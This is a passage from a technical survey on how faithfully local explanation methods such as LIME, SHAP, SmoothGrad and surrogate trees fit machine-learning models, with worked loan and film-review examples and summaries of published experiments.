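| Integrated Gradients | Instance scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Squared gap in slopes |
| Gradient × Input | Instance scaled by a factor close to 1 | Squared gap in slopes |
| LIME | Features switched off at random, with distance weights | Squared gap in outputs |
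| KernelSHAP | Features switched off at random, with Shapley weights | Squared gap in outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Squared gap in outputs |

The version of LIME in this table does not use bins. Most of the proofs are short. For example, SmoothGrad returns the average of a set of slopes, and the average is the number with the smallest total squared distance to those slopes.

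With normally distributed noise, both losses lead to the same weights in the long run if the model is differentiable, but not if it has steps. The bank's model has a slope of zero everywhere except at its cut-offs, so matching slopes gives her debt a weight of zero at any noise level. Matching outputs gives it a negative weight if the noise moves her debt across the cut-off.

Han and colleagues then prove their "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any surrogate in the family G can achieve over the whole input space. For any explanation that fits one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of the same instance in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G). To prove this, they take the input where the explanation's loss is largest. That loss is at least d(f, G), because no surrogate in G has a smaller worst case. They then choose a neighbourhood of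 the instance that includes that input.

In the loan example, with absolute error as the loss, d(f, G) is 0.075 for surrogates that add up a weight for debt and a weight for time in the job. If an explanation puts a weight of 0.30 on debt and is exact for every applicant with a short time in the job, it is wrong by at least 0.15 for some applicant with a long time in the job, whatever weight it puts on time in the job.

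The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood may extend far beyond what a user would call local, and because the loss is a maximum, one badly fitted input is enough to make it large. The proof does not use the good fit in the first neighbourhood, so it does not show that a good fit in one place causes a bad fit in another. It also does not rule out that the same method would fit the second neighbourhood well if refitted there. When f belongs to G, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem is vacuous.

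Han and colleagues propose using that last case as a test. If f is linear, a method should recover it. On continuous data, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients return the model's weights, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For f = 2x at x = 3, the first group returns 2, which is how much f rises when x increases by one, and the second returns 6, which is how much f falls when x is set to zero. Both are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to x. Switching features on and off can also miss an effect. If f = sin(πx) and x is 1, the output is zero whether the feature is on or off, even though the curve is steep at x = 1.

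In their experiment on a neural network that predicts life expectancy, which explanation methods did best depended on how the features were altered. For 100 instances, they altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest and counted a small change in output as a success. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when they set those features to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added noise.

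### Fit on instances the explainer has not seen

Anyone with access to f can check LIME's fit by drawing new perturbations. Some explainers, including MAPLE and RL-LIM, instead fit all their surrogates to one fixed set of real records, giving more weight to the records near each instance. This avoids implausible loan files, but the surrogates may overfit those records. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) bounds how much worse the fit can be on new records.

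They use a measure called mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, or MNF. Ordinary neighbourhood fidelity starts from a real record and tests its surrogate on artificial points nearby. MNF draws a real record x, picks a nearby point v, and tests whether v's surrogate predicts f at x:

MNF = E over x [ E over v near x [ (f(x) − gᵥ(x))² ] ]

It is an error, so lower is better, and the surrogates always face realistic inputs. Under their theorem, with high probability over the draw of m records,

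MNF on new records ≤ MNF on the fitting records + C · ρ · R · ln m

C is a constant. R is the Rademacher complexity of a single surrogate. It measures how well the surrogate could fit pure noise, and typically falls as 1/√m. The new quantity is ρ, the disjointedness factor, which equals 1 if all neighbourhoods coincide and √m if none overlap.

In their simplest setting, with 10,000 records and neighbourhoods that each cover 1% of them, ρ is 10. The penalty ρ/√m is then 10/100, the same as for one surrogate fitted to 100 records, the number in each neighbourhood.

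The proof treats the collection of surrogates as a random function that predicts f at x by picking a nearby v at random and using its surrogate. There are infinitely many surrogates, so the proof cannot rely on counting them. But overlapping neighbourhoods share records, and ρ limits how many separate pieces the collection effectively has.

This works against the curvature bound. Halving r cuts that bound to a quarter, but in a table with ten evenly spread columns it also leaves each neighbourhood with about a thousandth of its records. If no neighbourhoods overlap, the penalty no longer shrinks as records accumulate and the guarantee is worthless. Li and colleagues saw the trade-off in experiments with neural networks on several regression datasets. As they widened the neighbourhoods, error on the fitting records rose steadily, while error on new records fell over part of the range. With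 suitable widths, ρ grew only roughly as m^0.2, slowly enough for the guarantee to improve with more data.

This theorem gives an applicant little reassurance about her own case, because it bounds an average over all instances. It also assumes that f and the neighbourhoods were fixed in advance, using separate data. Existing explainers do not minimise MNF, so the theorem applies to them only indirectly. Li and colleagues also warn that practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap in high-dimensional data such as images.

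### Estimating whether an explanation holds for other people

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, take a different approach, for models that return a label. They compare the instance x with another instance y, drawn from the population in which people will use the model:

consistency = Pr( f(y) = f(x), given that y receives the same explanation as x )

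sufficiency = Pr( f(y) = f(x), given that x's explanation applies to y )

Suppose the bank explains a refusal by citing "large debt and short time in the job". Consistency is the share of applicants given that explanation whom the model also refuses. Sufficiency is the share refused among everyone with a large debt and a short time in the job, whatever explanation they received. For rule-based explanations such as Anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision.

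LIME has no sufficiency score, because a list of weights does not specify which cases it applies to. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) avoids this gap by defining a local explanation as a region paired with a classifier that is valid on it. Dasgupta and colleagues can still assess LIME's consistency, and they show that it is imperfect, while SHAP's is perfect. SHAP's perfect score reflects only that its contributions add up to the prediction.

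To estimate either measure, they draw n instances. For each one, they find the other sampled instances that share its explanation, or to which its explanation applies, and calculate the share with the same label. If there are none, the instance scores zero. The average of these scores has a mean squared error of at most

4/n + ( Σ p(π) · e^(−(n−1)q(π)) )²

where p(π) is how often explanation π occurs and q(π) is how often it applies (for consistency, the two are equal). The first term is ordinary sampling noise. The second comes from explanations too rare to appear twice, and it makes the estimate too low.

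The required sample size therefore depends on the number of distinct explanations. For a decision tree that explains itself, both measures are exactly 1. With 2,048 leaves, the estimate needed 4,300 samples to reach 0.9. This is close to the formula's prediction of about 4,700, the point where the second term's bias falls to 0.1 if the leaves are equally common. The paper also gives a simpler rule that uses only the number of possible explanations, but it requires about 14 million samples for the same accuracy, so the full formula is a much better guide.

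If every explanation is unique, consistency and sufficiency can't be estimated. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although both measures are 1 for one explainer and 0.5 for the other. In practice, on a dataset of adults' incomes, they estimated SHAP's consistency at 0.02, when the true value is 1, because almost no two people had the same contributions. One form of rounding raised the estimate to 0.95. The impossibility applies only to comparing people who share an explanation, so an auditor who can query f near an instance can still measure RMSE there.

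The scores also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data into a group with about 90% low earners and a nearly balanced group. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first group (0.934) and SHAP in the second (0.885). But if the model's labels in the first group are split 90 to 10, giving everyone the same empty explanation would score 0.82, so Anchors' 0.934 is less impressive than it looks.

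### What an explanation rules out

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. It starts with a set of functions that f might belong to and keeps those that agree with f's prediction at the instance. The explanation is informative if the subset of these functions that would also produce the same explanation has a lower Rademacher complexity than all those that agree with the prediction.

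By this definition, the gradient at an instance is uninformative if all we know is that f is differentiable, because a function with the stated value and slope there can still bend arbitrarily sharply nearby. Gradients become informative when f has small slopes and low curvature. This is consistent with the bound at the start of this section, since if we know H, the value and slope determine f to within Hr²/2. SHAP and Anchors are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for shallow ones.

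Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are meaningless unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. Their theorems support this for an explanation given on its own, but less well for a surrogate that comes with a measured error on fresh points, because that error is extra information about f. Similarly, in one of their own remedies, an explanation becomes informative if someone attests that it holds throughout a region around the instance.

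### What a fidelity figure needs beside it

The loan surrogate fitted to all four combinations has an R² of 0.67, and the one fitted only to people with a short time in the job has an R² of 1. If the bank sent our applicant either number alone, she could not tell whether clearing her debt would get her the loan.

She could use a figure that came with its neighbourhood and loss, such as "an RMSE of 0.02, over 1,000 new files that differ from yours only in debt, by up to $5,000". The number depends on each of these details. A different range of debts may include or exclude a step in the model. If the loss compares slopes instead of outputs, a surrogate that ignores her debt can score perfectly.

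## How the complexity setting limits fidelity

A poor fit may only mean that the explanation is too short. For a linear surrogate, the complexity setting is K, the number of features it may use. LIME users can raise K without querying the black-box model again, because the same perturbations work for every K. A longer explanation can fit better, but only up to a point, because a sum of separate weights cannot express some kinds of behaviour, however many features it includes.

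### A model with six features

Suppose a model scores film reviews by looking for six words:

f = 0.4z₁ + 0.3z₂ + 0.2z₃ + 0.1z₄ + 0.4·z₅·z₆

Each z is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The first four words each add a fixed amount. The last two add 0.4 if both are present and nothing otherwise, as "not" and "bad" might. The neighbourhood consists of all 64 combinations, with equal weights. The best linear surrogates are:

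| K | Feature added | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 2 | z₂ | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 3 | one of z₃, z₅, z₆ | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 4 | another of z₃, z₅, z₆ | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 5 | the last of z₃, z₅, z₆ | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 6 | z₄ | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The best R² on the fitting sample cannot fall as K rises, because any five-feature surrogate is also a six-feature surrogate with one weight set to zero. R² on fresh perturbations can fall if the extra feature fits only noise. LIME's shortcuts can also make R² fall as K rises. Lasso sometimes drops a feature as its penalty relaxes, so the features it selects for K = 6 need not include the five it selected for K = 5.

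The gains shrink because the surrogate includes the features with the largest effects first. When the features are independent and each is present half the time, a feature with weight w accounts for w²/4 of the variance of f. The total variance is 0.105, of which the first word accounts for 0.4²/4 = 0.04, or 38%, and the fourth for only 2%. "Not" and "bad" each get a weight of 0.2, because adding either word raises the score by 0.4 in the half of the reviews that contain the other.

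The part of f that no K can capture is

0.4 · (z₅ − ½) · (z₆ − ½)

This equals +0.1 when a review has both words or neither, and −0.1 when it has only one. The six-feature surrogate is therefore off by exactly 0.1 on all 64 combinations, which accounts for the missing 10% of the variance.

A higher R² does not make each line of the explanation more accurate. The two-feature surrogate has an R² of only 0.60, but both of its weights, 0.4 and 0.3, are exactly right. The six-feature surrogate has an R² of 0.90, but it implies that deleting "not" from a review with all six words lowers the score by 0.2, when the actual drop is 0.4.

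The words z₃, z₅ and z₆ in the table each explain the same share of the variance, so which of them appear at K = 3 or K = 4 depends on sampling noise. Two runs could produce different lists with practically the same R². Stopping at K = 2 or K = 5 avoids this.

If the features depend on each other, the gains may not shrink as more features are added. Take f = z₁ − z₂, where the two features have the same value 90% of the time and each is present half the time. Using either feature alone gives an R² of 0.10, and using both gives 1. LIME's default sampler for tables avoids this problem because it samples each column independently. A sampler that imitates real data would not, so a small gain from one feature does not prove that the next gain will be small too.

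### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

The other way to improve the fit is to explain less of the model. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe a trade-off among the surrogate's complexity, its fidelity, and its coverage, which is how much of the input space the explanation is meant to apply to. In one of their toy examples, a decision tree with seven leaves agrees with the black-box model on 92% of a grid spanning the data. They argue that over a smaller region, a tree of that size could do at least as well, or a smaller tree could do as well. But an accurate, simple explanation of a tiny region would probably not be very useful. If two explanations are equally simple and accurate, they prefer the one with more coverage.

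To test this, Poyiadzi and colleagues drew 2,000 points uniformly from a ball around the instance and varied the ball's radius. The first black box was a neural network trained on "half-moons", a standard dataset of two interlocking crescents. The surrogate was a logistic regression with one weight for each of the two features, so its complexity stayed fixed. As the radius shrank over four steps, the surrogate's agreement with the network rose twice and then levelled off. The weight on the first feature was positive in the largest ball and negative in the smaller ones. They then fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, on 200 points each, and accuracy was again lower in larger balls.

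Next, they used trees to explain a network trained on the "circles" data, where one class surrounds the other. Trees of unlimited depth fitted well and became simpler as the ball shrank. They also tested trees limited to depths of 4 and 1.

Reducing coverage improves fidelity only if the surrogate can represent the shape of the model's decision boundary in the smaller region. A depth-1 tree may not be able to, because it makes a single cut on a single feature. Suppose the instance lies on the boundary at a place where it runs diagonally. Close up, the boundary looks like a straight line at 45 degrees, and the best vertical or horizontal cut disagrees with it on a quarter of the ball around the instance. Agreement stays near 75% however small the ball becomes. A logistic regression could match the same boundary almost perfectly.

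The last experiment varied complexity and coverage together. Poyiadzi and colleagues turned a diabetes dataset into a classification task by splitting its target at the median, and fitted logistic regressions with a Lasso penalty. They relaxed the penalty step by step, which produced a path of surrogates that went from using no features to using many. At smaller radii, accuracy along the path was generally higher and the path started with fewer features, so the surrogates were at least as accurate and no more complex.

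That evidence is weaker than it looks because accuracy measures label agreement, which can be close to 100% in a small enough ball even if the explanation uses no features. The half-moons results are more convincing because they give agreement separately for each class.

With R² as the score, a smaller neighbourhood can even make a short explanation look worse. Suppose we narrow the neighbourhood in the film-review example so that each word is present 90% of the time. The six-feature surrogate's R² rises from 0.90 to 0.97. The two-feature surrogate's R² falls from 0.60 to 0.50, even though its RMSE improves from 0.21 to 0.16. Most reviews now contain both "not" and "bad", so each of these words has a larger effect, and two features explain a smaller share of the variance. In the best two-feature explanation, "not" or "bad" also replaces z₂.

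### Agreement after the cut to a few features

Some explanations start out long, and the software shortens them for display. SHAP gives every feature a contribution, but a user may see only the largest few. Amparore and colleagues (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, built a framework called LEAF that includes a score for what is left after the cut:

local concordance = max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|)

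Here g keeps only K features. If we cut our loan applicant's Shapley explanation to the line about her debt, it gives 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. The bank's model gives 0.40, so the local concordance is 0.85.

Amparore and colleagues illustrate the score with a random forest that uses ten features, including personality traits, to predict whether someone is a frequent caffeine user. For one person, the forest returns 0.72. They ran LIME and SHAP 50 times each, requesting four features in each explanation.

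| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Local concordance (K = 4) | 0.78 | 0.949 |
| Local fidelity (F1) | 0.762 | 0.375 |

SHAP's four largest contributions give an output of 0.67 instead of 0.72. The difference of 0.05 is small, but it is only the net effect of the six omitted features, and it would be the same if one of them added 0.20 and another subtracted 0.15. LIME's score of 0.78 is poor, because a surrogate that returned 0.5 for everyone would score the same here.

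The ranking reverses for local fidelity. LEAF computes local fidelity as F1, which measures agreement between labels, on perturbations sampled the way LIME samples them. Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that this favours LIME, because LIME fits its surrogate to such points and SHAP does not. The two rows therefore measure different things, one at the instance itself and the other in the area around it.

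LEAF also has a prescriptivity score, which is closer to what a loan applicant needs. To compute it, LEAF finds the nearest point where the surrogate's output reaches the decision threshold, then measures how close the black-box model's output is to the threshold there. In one example, a neural network gives a fictional patient a heart-risk score of 0.81. LEAF follows SHAP's explanation and changes three features, including systolic blood pressure, which it lowers from 235 to 125.5. The network's output falls to about 0.49. Amparore and colleagues chose this case because it works well. In the caffeine example, SHAP also scores better than LIME on prescriptivity, despite SHAP's low F1.

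They then varied K for 100 people from the same dataset, using six kinds of classifier. SHAP's local concordance rose with K for all six. LIME's stayed low for nearest-neighbour models, neural networks and support vector machines, even at high K. Local fidelity barely changed with K over the range they tested, and was very poor for neural networks and support vector machines whichever explainer they used. This would follow if most of the error came from the surrogate being linear and little came from missing features, although F1 is too coarse to show small improvements.

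### Trees as surrogates

If the linear form is the problem, a different kind of surrogate might do better. A regression tree splits the inputs step by step and returns the average output in each final group, or leaf. *LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes at once, so the explanations of different classes cannot contradict each other.

For images, a deep enough decision tree can fit the model perfectly. If LIME divides a photograph into d patches, each shown or blacked out, there are only 2ᵈ possible perturbations. A tree of depth d has a leaf for each one and can store the model's output there, so it works as a lookup table and doesn't need to generalise. With 10 patches, it has 1,024 leaves. This guarantee doesn't hold for tabular data, because many different loan files fall in the same ranges and so share a leaf, and the model may score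 them differently.

A smaller tree can still be exact for some inputs. In each leaf, Sokol and Flach find the perturbation with the fewest patches removed and replace the leaf's average with the model's output for that perturbation. Explanations that refer only to these inputs, such as "if the ball were hidden, the model would predict golden retriever", are correct, but the tree fits the other inputs in the leaf less well.

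They compared the trees with LIME on three image datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and two tabular datasets (Wine and Forest Covertypes), explaining the top three classes for each instance. LIME could use every feature. The ordinary trees were more faithful than LIME at two-thirds of its complexity. On images, the trees with corrected leaves were more faithful than LIME at three-quarters of its complexity.

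A tree at "two-thirds of its complexity" can still seem more complex than a linear surrogate at full complexity, because Sokol and Flach measure the two differently. A tree's complexity is its depth divided by the number of features, and a linear surrogate's is the share of its weights that are not zero. For a picture with 12 patches, a tree at two-thirds complexity has a depth of 8 and up to 256 leaves, while LIME at full complexity has 12 weights.

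For the film-review model, the best tree of depth 4 has an R² of 0.93, which is higher than any linear surrogate can reach, because the tree can split on "not" and then on "bad" within the same branch. But it needs 16 leaves, and an exact tree needs 48. A tree can represent combinations of features with few leaves but needs many to represent sums, because it has to repeat the effect of z₁ in every branch.

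Sokol and Flach respond that nobody has to look at the whole tree. Software can extract a counterfactual, an answer to a what-if question or a chart of feature importance, and these stay short however large the tree is. This reply works well for counterfactuals and what-if answers, because each is a claim about a particular input and the tree can produce a correct one. It works less well for the importance chart, because the chart's values are always positive and do not belong to any one class. A reader could not use them to predict the model's output even if the tree matched the model perfectly.

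In a pilot study, eight participants, six of whom had a background in machine learning, gave 25% more correct answers with the tree than with LIME when asked how one object in a picture affected the model's confidence in another. All eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and rated extracting explanations from the tree difficult or very difficult. The sample is far too small to settle which is better for readers, but the results suggest that ease of reading is a poor sign of understanding.

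### Splines and soft trees

Splines are a compromise between lines and trees. HF-LIME, a method by Shrestha and colleagues, uses multivariate adaptive regression splines, which join straight pieces at points called knots. Each piece is a hinge function, such as max(0, x − t), which is zero up to the knot t and rises steadily after it. Multiplying hinges from different features lets the surrogate represent interactions. HF-LIME also draws its perturbations directly from a ball around the instance.

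In tests on five tabular datasets, with three black boxes (naive Bayes, a random forest and a neural network) and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's RMSE was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. In the same comparison, LEMON, which uses the same kind of sampling as HF-LIME but keeps a linear surrogate, already had an RMSE 47% lower than LIME's. Most of the improvement over LIME therefore came from sampling points in the right place. The spline reduced the remaining error by 32%.

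That 32% varies a lot with the model being explained. At LIME's default kernel width, averaging the results over the five datasets gives:

| Black box | LEMON (linear) | HF-LIME (spline) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| Neural network | 0.253 | 0.241 |

For the network trained on breast-cancer data, the spline had a higher error than the line (0.287 against 0.228), although Shrestha and colleagues say HF-LIME had the lowest error throughout.

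The HF-LIME paper also states that splines are about as interpretable as linear regression, but it offers no test with readers. Its method of summarising a spline gives a reason to doubt the claim. HF-LIME treats the coefficient of each hinge as that hinge's contribution, then aggregates the contributions that involve the same feature. If aggregating means adding, the summary can be badly wrong. For example, a straight line with a slope of 1 can be written as max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x). The coefficients, 1 and −1, add up to zero, so a feature with a steady effect would appear to have none. The RMSE would not reveal this error, because it measures the spline and not the summary. Scoring the explanation after the cut, as LEAF does, would be useful here too.

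Bouyahia and Kalogeratos soften a tree instead. Their surrogate, a neural decision tree, starts as an ordinary regression tree. They replace each yes-or-no split with a gradual one and then adjust all the splits and leaves together by gradient descent. The black box in their experiments is a neural network with four hidden layers, and the scores are R² on perturbations around each instance:

| Dataset | Linear | Plain tree | Neural tree |
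|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree beats the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets. On California Housing, where the linear surrogate is nearly useless, the neural tree matches the network closely. The linear surrogate clearly wins on Ames Housing and also beats the plain tree on Diabetes, probably because the network's output in those neighbourhoods is close to a sum of separate effects. A linear surrogate captures these with one weight per feature, while a tree needs many steps. A richer surrogate is therefore not automatically more faithful, and it makes sense to try the linear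 one first. On Wine, Digits and Covertype, even the best surrogate leaves more than a third of the variance unexplained.

The gain in fidelity comes with some loss of stability. On Digits, the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs falls from 0.980 with the linear surrogate to 0.816 with the neural tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation reflects the surrogate's greater expressive power and may help someone find the most faithful explanation. It could help an analyst who runs the method many times and compares the scores, but it doesn't help a loan applicant who receives only one explanation.

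They also say that users can still follow a path from root to leaf and read it as a rule, but gradual splits make that rule approximate. With their settings, and inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, a value 0.2 above a threshold initially produces a signal of about 0.2, where an ordinary tree would produce 1. Several leaves can then contribute to the prediction, and the path to one leaf omits the others' contributions. Their plots show that a tree with softened splits fits badly until it has been retrained, so the original tree's rules can't be relied on to describe the final surrogate.

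### Adding interaction terms

A simpler remedy is to keep the linear form and let it include products of features. If the surrogate for film reviews can use z₅·z₆ as a single term, the best R² for one to five terms is 0.38, 0.67, 0.88, 0.98 and 1. Five terms now give an exact fit, whereas six single features left an error of 0.10. The explanation is shorter and more accurate, but one of its lines is harder to read because "not" no longer has its own weight and its effect depends on whether "bad" is present.

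The right products are hard to find when the input has many features. Ten columns have 45 pairs, which is manageable. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so a search on a few thousand perturbations will find many products that fit by chance. SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from 2025 for explaining language models, deal with this by assuming that only a few interactions matter. SPEX looks for them with a sparse Fourier transform, while ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. If the model's behaviour depends on a great many interactions, no short list of terms will reproduce it, however good the search is.

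### Choosing K from a fidelity curve

A plot of error against K shows whether a longer explanation is worth having. Drawing it requires two sets of perturbations, both run through the black-box model. Surrogates with K = 0, 1, 2 and so on are fitted to the first set, and the RMSE of each is computed on the second. Scoring every K on the same fresh points prevents differences between samples from favouring one value. The surrogate at K = 0 is a constant, so its error gives a scale for judging the others. If that error is tiny, the model hardly varies in this neighbourhood, and "nothing here makes much difference" is an accurate explanation.

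Poyiadzi and colleagues list several ways to set up the choice, including fixing the coverage and number of features to find the best fit, or fixing the accuracy to find the coverage and complexity it requires. Someone who has to make a decision should usually fix the error, since the decision determines how much error is tolerable, and then use the smallest K that meets that limit. Sokol and Flach's algorithm does this by adding splits until the loss falls below a level the user sets. Rule methods such as Anchors similarly fix the precision and let the rule's length vary.

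In the film-review example, K = 4 is enough for a tolerance of 0.16, but K = 5 is better because K = 4 would list two of the three tied words and leave out the third for no reason. The curve should also extend to the longest explanation that a reader could use, because features that depend on each other can produce a small gain followed by a large one. The right K differs between instances, so an average curve over many of them is only a starting point.

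If the error curve flattens above the tolerance, raising K will not help. For the applicant's loan, with all four combinations of debt and time in the job equally common, the RMSE is 0.130 at K = 0, 0.106 at K = 1 and 0.075 at K = 2. It stays at 0.075 up to K = 10 because the other eight columns don't affect the score. A bank that wants an error of at most 0.05 can either add a term for having both debt and a short time in the job, which removes the error, or limit the coverage to applicants with a short time in the job, where a single weight of 0.30 on debt is exact. Either explanation would show the applicant that clearing her debt raises her score to 0.70.

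## Experiments on the size and shape of the neighbourhood

Limiting the explanation to fewer applicants removed the error in the loan example, and Poyiadzi and colleagues' surrogates agreed better with the model as the ball around the instance shrank. But experiments with LIME show that a smaller neighbourhood often does not give a more faithful explanation. LIME can fit worse close to the instance than far from it, and narrowing the kernel to fix this can leave an explanation in which every weight is zero.

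### How well LIME fits close to the instance

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) tested LIME's explanations at different distances from the instance. They trained a random forest on the half-moons data and ran LIME on three of its predictions. They filled a ball around each instance with evenly spread points and measured how well the surrogate separated the forest's two classes there. They repeated the test in larger and larger balls without refitting the surrogate.

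Their score was AUC, the probability that the surrogate gives a higher output to a random point from one class than to a random point from the other. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It was clearly lower in small balls than in large ones, so the explanations were least accurate around the cases they were meant to explain. LIME's boundary lines for the three instances had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary runs in a different direction near each instance. In one case, LIME's line sloped up where the nearest part of the forest's boundary slopes down.

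This happens because LIME spreads its perturbations over the range of the whole dataset and relies on the weights to make the fit local. A feature that matters everywhere can then hide one that matters only near the instance. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper describes a random forest whose output rises and falls in waves as one feature increases. Near one instance the output falls steeply, and LIME finds a slope of −4.5 with a kernel width of 0.08. With a width of 2, the slope averages 0.64, so the explanation gets the direction of the effect wrong.

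Laugel and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, a narrower kernel, choosing a reduced width for each dataset based on how well it performed. On the half-moons data, the average AUC in small balls rose from 0.89 to 0.96. On three real datasets it rose by only 0.01 to 0.03, and on data about tennis matches it fell from 0.85 to 0.83.

AUC depends only on the order of the surrogate's outputs, so a surrogate could get the size of every effect wrong and still score 1. AUC is also undefined when every point in the ball has the same label, as happens when the ball is too small to reach the decision boundary, a possibility Laugel and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are therefore most informative about instances near the boundary.

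### Why a narrow kernel can empty an explanation

In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) ran LIME on a random forest trained on wine data, with column binning turned off. At a kernel width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a weight of zero. The feature ranking changed between widths of 0.75 and 100. For the two instances they plotted, R² did not exceed 0.6 at any width.

This happens because LIME draws its perturbations before it applies the kernel. Narrowing the kernel therefore reduces the weight of distant points without adding any new ones near the instance. In the wine example, nearly all the weight ended up on the instance itself.

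We can calculate when this happens for a ten-column loan file under the package's defaults. The 5,000 perturbations have a combined weight of about 2,600 at the default kernel width of 2.37, about 150 at a width of 1, and about 0.14 at a width of 0.5. The ridge penalty stays the same, so at narrow widths it outweighs the error in matching the model and shrinks the surrogate's coefficients towards zero. Suppose a large debt lowers the score by 0.30 whatever the other columns contain. The explanation shows an effect of about 0.29 at a width of 1, but only about 0.01 at a width of 0.5. At a width of 0.1, a file that differs from the applicant's in a single column has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²², and the effect disappears.

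*GLIME* reports the same problem for images, where most perturbations have such small weights that the penalty dominates the fit. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) argue that LIME should drop the penalty because ridge regression is useful for noisy data, and the black-box model's outputs contain no noise.

Dropping the penalty would stop the shrinkage, but it would not add points near the applicant. With binning off and two independent columns, about 1,970 of 5,000 perturbations should fall within one standard deviation of an average applicant, but with ten columns the expected number is less than one. With a narrow kernel, LIME then fits a line to the handful of points that happen to be closest. Kopper found that LIME failed at very small widths even when the black-box model was a linear regression, which a linear surrogate can match perfectly in a neighbourhood of any size.

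### Sampling at the scale of the kernel

Gaudel and colleagues' repair, s-LIME, uses the kernel width to draw the perturbations. For tables, it adds normally distributed noise to the instance, with the width as the standard deviation. For images, it fades each patch towards black by a random amount up to the width, whereas LIME switches patches off. Every perturbation has equal weight, so a small neighbourhood contains as many useful points as a large one. If the model is smooth, the surrogate's weights approach the model's slopes as the width approaches zero.

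Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods at the width that gave each its highest average R². Some of the results are:

| Black box and data | s-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Compas (criminal records) | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Neural network, Compas | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Random forest, Compas | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ResNet, FordA (time series) | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.84 | 0.55 |
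| VGG16, MNIST (images) | 0.56 | 0.57 |

These scores probably overstate how well s-LIME performs, because each method is scored on its own neighbourhood, and a smooth model is easy to fit in a tiny region. A second comparison avoids this problem by checking whether the explanations include the features that the model uses. For the logistic regression on Compas, s-LIME found all of them and LIME found 52%. For a decision tree on the same data, s-LIME found 66% and LIME found 65%.

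s-LIME does not help much with trees because their outputs are flat between steps. When its width is small enough, it too gives every feature a weight of zero, and the weights are correct, as they were for the applicant who owes $21,000 when the cut-off is $20,000. An empty explanation can therefore mean either that the model is flat around the instance or that LIME had no nearby points to fit. Querying the model at a few fresh points close to the instance would settle which.

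For smooth but complicated models, no single neighbourhood width works for every instance. Gaudel and colleagues tested a ResNet trained on StarlightCurves, a time-series dataset, and found that the best widths for three instances were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. Their method also cannot handle text, because a word cannot be partly present. GLIME can, because it keeps features either on or off and builds the weights into the sampling. But its basic version converges to the same explanation as LIME, only with fewer perturbations.

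### Choosing the width for each instance

*Green LIME* notes that a highly non-linear model needs a small kernel width, but that choosing the width is difficult, if not impossible, without knowing the model's shape. Visani and colleagues developed OptiLIME, which searches for a separate width for each instance, using a trade-off between fit and stability (how little the explanation changes between runs). They demonstrated the trade-off on a polynomial with one input, where R² tended to fall and stability to rise as the kernel widened. Both measures were noisy because each run of LIME draws different perturbations.

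The user sets a target T for R², and OptiLIME looks for the kernel width that maximises

T − | R² − T |

This is largest when R² equals the target. Because R² falls on average as the kernel widens, the width at that point is also roughly the widest that meets the target, and therefore the most stable. The search uses Bayesian optimisation to cope with the noise, choosing each new width from the earlier results.

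Visani and colleagues tried the search with a target of 0.9 on a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 clinical features. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The search chose a smaller width for the younger person, and that explanation was less stable. The two effects of age are not strictly comparable, because they are averages over neighbourhoods of different sizes. Each explanation took about two minutes on a laptop.

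Using a fixed target for R² can also lead to a poor choice of neighbourhood size. Suppose again that f(x) = x² and every point in the neighbourhood is equally likely. At x = 1, R² is 0.9 when the half-width is 1.29, and the RMSE is 0.50. At x = 2, the same R² gives a half-width of 2.58 and an RMSE of 1.99, about four times as large, only because the curve is steeper there. At x = 0, R² is zero at every width, so no width meets the target. A target for the RMSE would avoid these problems. For instance, an RMSE of 0.1 gives a half-width of 0.58 at all three points.

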